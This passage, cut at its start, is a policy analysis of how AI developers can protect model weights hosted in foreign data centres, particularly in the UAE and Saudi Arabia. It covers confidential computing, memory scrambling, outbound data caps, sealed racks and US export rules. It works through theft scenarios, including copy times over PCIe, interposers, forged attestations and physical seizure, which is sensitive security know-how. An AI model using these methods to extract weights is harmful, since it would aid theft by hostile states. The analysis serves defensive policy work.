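The sites have to exchange data at every layer, because a network performs other operations between these multiplications. With 100 layers, the delay is at least 100 × 50 milliseconds, or 5 seconds, per token. A 500-token answer would take about 42 minutes. The sites would need further cryptography to hide *x* and *Wx*, which together can reveal *W*.

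Running complete copies in several countries makes the weights less safe, because a thief can choose the weakest site. The SL5 standard requires each protected group of machines to stay within one building and forbids direct network connections between groups, so it would rule out both kinds of split.

CloakLM divides the weights on a much smaller scale by scattering them across a GPU's memory. Jain and colleagues tested it on models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. They reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of unprotected weights from a memory copy in about eight hours, but could not reconstruct 64 megabytes in that time when CloakLM was used. Shuffling the weights took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and did not measurably slow the model's answers. CloakLM also floods the PCIe connection with harmless traffic, which made loading slower.

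The simulated attacker had to try different orders of the fragments. But a GPU usually stores the tables that map its memory in that same memory, so a complete copy might include the information needed to reassemble the weights. Adding CloakLM to a confidential GPU takes few extra resources, but a developer should expect it to delay a state laboratory rather than stop it.

### Limits on outbound traffic

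Model weights are much larger than the answers a model produces, so a developer can cap the rate at which data leaves the secure area without blocking normal use. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte would take more than 11 days to send. The SL5 standard calls for hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if an intruder goes unnoticed. Such a cap is a good defence against a hacker in another country.

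A cap on that connection would barely delay the theft of the weight key, which is small and decrypts the file the host already has. If the host can read the decrypted weights, it does not need the connection, because it can copy them to a disk in the next rack and have someone carry the disk out. Jain and colleagues put the time to copy 48 gigabytes from a GPU over PCIe at about 45 seconds, so a terabyte would take about 16 minutes. CloakLM's extra traffic would lengthen this to nearly three hours, which is still little obstacle to a host that controls the building.

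### Keeping the best model at home

Hosting only an older or less capable model abroad limits the loss even if every other defence fails. The developer can serve its strongest model from home to foreign customers who can accept the delay and whose data is allowed to leave their country. This needs no new technology, but it may disappoint a government that wanted the best model hosted within its borders.

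A model's age alone is a poor guide to whether it is safe to send abroad. For example, a developer should also keep an older model at home if it still gives unusual help with cyberattacks.

### Combinations

With today's equipment, a developer could combine confidential computing and an approved-chip list with its own staff, cameras and short leases. The TEE would block software attacks that the staff cannot see, and the staff would guard against interposers, which the TEE cannot stop. Camera footage could give the developer grounds to end a lease before the host reported a problem. A state could still defeat this arrangement by developing an attack using spare servers and then storming the building, because the theft may take only minutes.

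Sealed racks in which only the GPUs can decrypt the weights would address more of that danger. Each rack could regularly signal that its enclosure was intact, as *Technical Options* suggests, and the developer could make that signal a condition of every lease. Attacking the CPU would no longer yield the weights, and breaking into a rack should erase them. But a state could buy similar racks and search for a flaw for years without the developer knowing. The SL5 task force wants developers to be able to reach its top security level by 2028 or 2029, which leaves little time because nobody yet sells the chips these racks would need.

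A developer that cannot wait for stronger protection could put an older model in the guarded foreign site and keep its strongest one at home, so that the loss from a successful seizure would be tolerable. This leaves out customers such as a defence ministry that needs the strongest model and cannot let its data leave the country. To serve them, the developer would have to put its best weights within the host's reach.

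## Do foreign AI compute deals require confidential computing?

The public documents behind the Gulf's AI data centres do not require confidential computing to protect model weights. RAND and OpenAI recommended the technology in 2024. A US export rule of January 2025 set detailed security conditions for weights held abroad, but the government withdrew it before companies had to comply. The US government has not published the conditions on which it released chips to the Gulf in November 2025, so those conditions could require confidential computing.

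| Document | Status | Protection of weights | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels (2024) | Recommendation | Measures for each level of attacker | Recommended from SL4 |
| OpenAI's call for secure infrastructure (2024) | Recommendation | Encryption until the weights reach the GPU | Recommended, as a technology to develop |
| US diffusion rule (January 2025) | Law, withdrawn | Export licence and security conditions | Not among the listed conditions |
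| UAE and Saudi deals (May 2025) | Agreements | Terms largely unpublished | Terms largely unpublished |
| Chip authorisations for G42 and Humain (November 2025) | Conditional permission | Conditions unpublished | Conditions unpublished |
| US rule on the UAE (July 2026) | Law | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's security statement for foreign projects | Company promise | Promised in general terms | Not named |

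### Two recommendations from 2024

RAND included TEEs among its measures for SL4, subject to the physical protection condition discussed earlier. OpenAI put trusted computing for AI chips first among the six proposals in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024). It wanted GPUs that could prove their identity, and weights that stayed encrypted until they were loaded onto a GPU. It also wanted developers to be able to encrypt a model so that only a particular group of GPUs could decrypt it.

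OpenAI wanted to protect weights from the host as well as from outside hackers. It wrote that cloud engineers and data centre technicians must not have unauthorised access to weights, even if an adversary had recruited them. It also suggested research into remote "kill switches" that could isolate a data centre or wipe its data.

Neither document binds anyone. OpenAI called confidential computing for GPUs "nascent", noted that the CPU versions had had vulnerabilities, and wrote that success was "far from given". It asked chip makers and researchers to improve the technology, but did not promise to keep its weights out of foreign data centres until they had.

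### The diffusion rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended export controls to the weights of advanced closed models. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a licence to send such weights to any country.

The rule exempted published weights and any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model. This threshold would have risen as published models improved, so a developer would no longer have needed a licence for a model once anyone could download one at least as good.

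Commerce would normally have refused a licence if the recipient was based outside the United States and 18 listed partners. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were not on the list, so an Emirati company such as G42 would have struggled to obtain frontier weights. But an American company could have placed its own weights in the UAE without a licence, provided the facility met three sets of conditions:

- **The building:** It had to meet the American government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, with a yearly certificate from an outside auditor. The server areas could have no windows. The site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
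- **The weights:** They had to be on devices that held no other organisation's data. The operator had to limit the rate at which data could leave through each connection.
- **The staff:** The operator had to vet everyone with access and run a programme to detect insider threats.

None of these conditions mentioned confidential computing, TEEs or remote attestation. The closest one required "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering". A TEE could have helped meet it, but an operator might have argued that seals and alarms were enough. Operators also had to follow a National Security Agency guide to AI security, which could have added further measures.

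The limit on outgoing data was unusually specific. If a thief could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that only accepts prompts and returns answers. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so for one terabyte of weights the restriction would have applied from

10¹² ÷ (15.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second.

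At four bytes per token, the protected server in Asad and Grunseid's main test produced about 10,000 bytes per second. Seven such servers sharing a connection would have exceeded the limit on outgoing data. Like other such limits, this one would have hindered a remote hacker far more than the host.

Commerce seems to have written the conditions mainly with China in mind. The checks on foreign ownership covered influence from Macau and a group of countries that includes China. The staff rules excluded people who had worked for those countries' governments, armed forces or intelligence services, but not people who had worked for the host country's. Operators also needed procedures to prevent chips from being seized, but the rule did not specify by whom.

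Commerce's programme for approved data centres also required companies storing frontier weights outside the listed countries to use facilities owned or operated by a company from a listed country. Stargate UAE might have qualified because OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, even though G42 builds and pays for it. An American operator would have helped prevent theft through software. But guards with 15 minutes to respond could have arrived too late to stop someone fitting an interposer, and the rule did not require the guards to work for the American operator.

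Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until 15 January 2026 to meet the three sets of security conditions, according to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, so no company had to meet the security conditions.

Parts of the diffusion rule nevertheless stayed in the regulations. Commerce wrote in July 2026 that they still contained a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, which it enforced only for certain destinations and companies. Although AGORA lists the whole rule as defunct, a developer that plans to export weights should ask Commerce to confirm in writing that it does not enforce the licence requirement for weights.

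### The Gulf deals and their unpublished terms

American concerns about AI investment in the Gulf have included model weights from the start. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* describes concern among lawmakers and analysts that American investment in G42 could help Chinese companies obtain model weights and advanced chips. G42 used to own stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. American intelligence agencies also learned in 2022 that it had allegedly provided Huawei with technology that China's military later used to extend the range of its missiles.

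In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a technology partnership centred on the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, calculated that the campus could support up to 2.5 million NVIDIA B200 GPUs. According to The National (2025), an Emirati newspaper, the two sides agreed on several security processes to ensure that the technology at the heart of the campus "remains in place". That wording is consistent with a promise not to pass on the chips, but it doesn't make clear whether the processes also address the copying of weights, which can happen without moving any chips.

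During the same period, Saudi Arabia made its own agreement for NVIDIA to supply 18,000 GPUs to Humain, a new AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump’s Middle East trip has helped strengthen AI deals in the region* (2025), said on 23 May that the details of the Gulf agreements were still not public.

In November 2025, the two companies received permission to buy Blackwell chips. Commerce made the permission conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Middle East Institute (2026), a research organisation in Washington. The institute urged the government to publish the requirements, arguing that chip makers and data centre operators needed to know them before they could invest with confidence.

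AI developers have a similar reason to want Commerce's requirements published. If Commerce already requires G42 to run its servers in confidential mode, a developer could build on that. If the requirements cover only the number and location of the chips, the developer has to negotiate protection for its weights itself. Only the parties to the arrangement know what the requirements cover.

### The July 2026 rule on the UAE

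Commerce then made it much easier to send chips to the UAE. Under a rule effective from 10 July 2026, set out in Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), approved organisations can receive advanced AI chips there without a licence. They include:

- UAE government agencies, among them the armed forces;
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, along with their subsidiaries.

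The rule does not mention model weights, attestation or TEEs. The passage closest to data centre security lets the American companies import equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras, for their sites. They may use it to watch for intruders, but the rule does not require them to.

Governments can easily attach security conditions to a licence. By dropping the licence requirement for approved companies, Commerce gave up one way of requiring confidential computing at their sites. It may have separate agreements with them, and it can still restrict exports for particular uses and users. It is unclear from the rule whether the November 2025 requirements still apply to G42.

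The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless Commerce gives notice otherwise. Commerce wrote that the two companies would have to apply to keep their status if they had not become "U.S. companies" by then. It did not say what that would involve for G42, which the UAE's national security adviser controls. Reincorporating in the United States would not by itself change who guards the servers in Abu Dhabi.

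If the companies apply, the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The decision depends on American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with export rules and its record of doing so. Commerce could use this review to ask for protection of weights, such as confidential mode on every server or the developer's own staff in the server room, but the rule doesn't require it to.

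The rule could also help a state that wanted to attack a confidential GPU. Emirati agencies can now legally import the same chips that a developer would use in Abu Dhabi, and could practise on them. There is no public evidence that any agency plans to do this. Published criticism has focused on the chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, for example, warns that China may find it easier to use American chips through data centres in the Middle East.

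### OpenAI's models inside the UAE

OpenAI already runs some of its models in the UAE. In 2026 it introduced "inference residency" there for eligible business and university customers (Middle East AI News, *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*). The GPUs that process these customers' prompts and files have to be in the UAE. A GPU cannot run a model without its weights, so OpenAI must have copies of the weights there.

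The list of models available in the UAE has varied. OpenAI's *Data residency for ChatGPT* lists only GPT-5.2, both in ChatGPT and for companies that connect their own software. One version of *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and another lists the whole GPT-5.6 family. None of these pages lists GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI may have written them before it released that model.

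The version that lists GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna also excludes image generation, search of OpenAI's own index, ChatGPT Work, improved memory and GPT-Live. OpenAI gives no reason for any of these limits. They may reflect a shortage of GPUs, unfinished engineering or something else, so they are not evidence that OpenAI keeps its best models out of the UAE to protect them.

The page is about customers' data. OpenAI explains that work done on ordinary processors, such as extracting text from a PDF, may still happen outside the country. It does not mention any protection for the weights or identify who owns or operates the building with the GPUs. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers* names Microsoft's Azure data centres in the UAE as the place where data is stored, and adds that OpenAI may later use its own infrastructure there. If Microsoft also provides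 the GPUs, the host is an American company operating in the UAE, and a developer's main worry would be that the state might seize the site or pressure local staff.

OpenAI makes broader promises in a security statement for OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with foreign governments. These include "hardware-backed security", strong encryption, and investment in protection against physical attacks and dishonest insiders. OpenAI also says nobody will gain access to its models without its direct approval. A confidential GPU would count as hardware-backed security, but so would a much simpler security chip. The statement does not mention TEEs or attestation, so a foreign partner or an American official could not use it to check how OpenAI protects a particular site.

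OpenAI also writes that some advanced models may carry risks that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments", and promises to assess the risks before each new deployment. Under this policy, it could keep a model out of a country. Neither its help pages nor the statement includes such an assessment for the UAE.

Some OpenAI models hosted in Abu Dhabi don't need confidential computing to protect their weights, because OpenAI has released those weights to the public and a host would gain nothing by stealing them. Customers have been able to run these models, called gpt-oss, on B200 GPUs there since June 2026, according to Oracle's *OpenAI gpt-oss Models Available on B200 Dedicated AI Clusters in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

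OpenAI's lack of public detail about weight protection extends beyond the Gulf to Europe. OpenAI began offering inference on European GPUs in January 2026, according to an update to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). The help page that covers both regions lists no special model limits for Europe, but it does not describe any protection of weights there either.

### The case for a requirement

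The theft of a model's weights can harm the public as well as the developer. In the introduction to the diffusion rule, Commerce cited assessments that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. A developer deciding whether to host a model abroad will weigh its own potential losses against the income from the site. It has less reason to consider the harm to others, so it may accept weaker protection than the public would want.

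Competition could weaken security. If one developer insists on attested servers and its own guards, a host can offer the contract to a rival that asks for less. A legal minimum would protect the more careful company from losing business. elsiejang1 writes in the blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a model is only as secure as the weakest chip and data centre where the developer deploys it. A government could set a minimum for every site at once.

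Some proposals for the Gulf would regulate the chips instead. New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* suggests making chip trackers a formal part of the rules between the two countries, with responses that depend on how often and when chips are diverted. A tracker could show that a GPU had been moved from Abu Dhabi to China, but it would not detect an interposer on a server that stayed in place.

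Proposals that name confidential computing as a way to protect weights, such as those from RAND and the SL5 task force, mostly set out what a secure data centre needs wherever it is located. A government could adapt them to a particular deal by writing the measures into an export approval or an agreement with the host country.

### The objections

The most serious objection to requiring confidential computing is that it could give false assurance. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, accepts that confidential computing makes weights more secure but argues that it does not provide true guarantees, because people still have to trust the hardware maker and others. A law that required only "a TEE" could make this worse, because a host could comply with Milan processors whose attestations it can forge, or with fully patched servers that it secretly opens and tampers with.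 Officials might then approve a site that they would otherwise have questioned.

This is a good argument against a one-line requirement, but a weaker one against requiring confidential computing at all. Without the technology, a host's administrator may be able to copy the weights with ordinary software. A better rule would also exclude processors with known unfixable flaws, prevent the host from controlling the key-release service, and specify who may enter the server rooms.

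The loss of performance is a minor objection for most services, since large models lose only a few per cent when they generate long answers. A larger problem may be that some equipment cannot comply. NVIDIA did not extend confidential computing to its Grace Blackwell racks until October 2026, almost a year after the United States allowed G42 and Humain to buy Blackwell chips. A strict requirement for confidential computing in November 2025 would have ruled out those racks or forced the buyers to choose smaller servers.

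The technology also has gaps that a law cannot fill. In the 2025 conference talk *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan listed efficient attestation, key management, secure connections between chips and protection of device memory among the areas where AI clusters still needed work. Some of these have improved since, and a law that required today's products could make it harder to adopt better ones. A government could avoid this by requiring a result, such as that the host's staff cannot read the weights, and updating the list of accepted methods separately.

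Requiring confidential computing could further delay projects that are already slow. According to Just Security, opaque deals and disputes within the American government have repeatedly held up AI exports to the Gulf. The Middle East Institute asks Washington to treat the Gulf states as trusted allies with faster procedures. The added delay would depend on how the government applied the requirement. Negotiating each case separately could take months, but companies could plan for a published standard before they ordered their servers. The secrecy of the present requirements may also cause delay.

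Host governments also object that a key-release service abroad lets a foreign company decide whether a ministry's AI system can restart. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* argues that data kept in local data centres may still be under the jurisdiction of the foreign companies that run them, and that Chinese open models may offer a cheaper and more adaptable alternative. A Gulf government that found the American terms humiliating could run one of those models on its own servers without relying on a foreign key service.

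Confidential computing can also keep a ministry's queries secret from the model's developer. An American negotiator could offer that privacy in return for protection of the model weights, which would give an Emirati official a reason to want confidential computing in the contract too.
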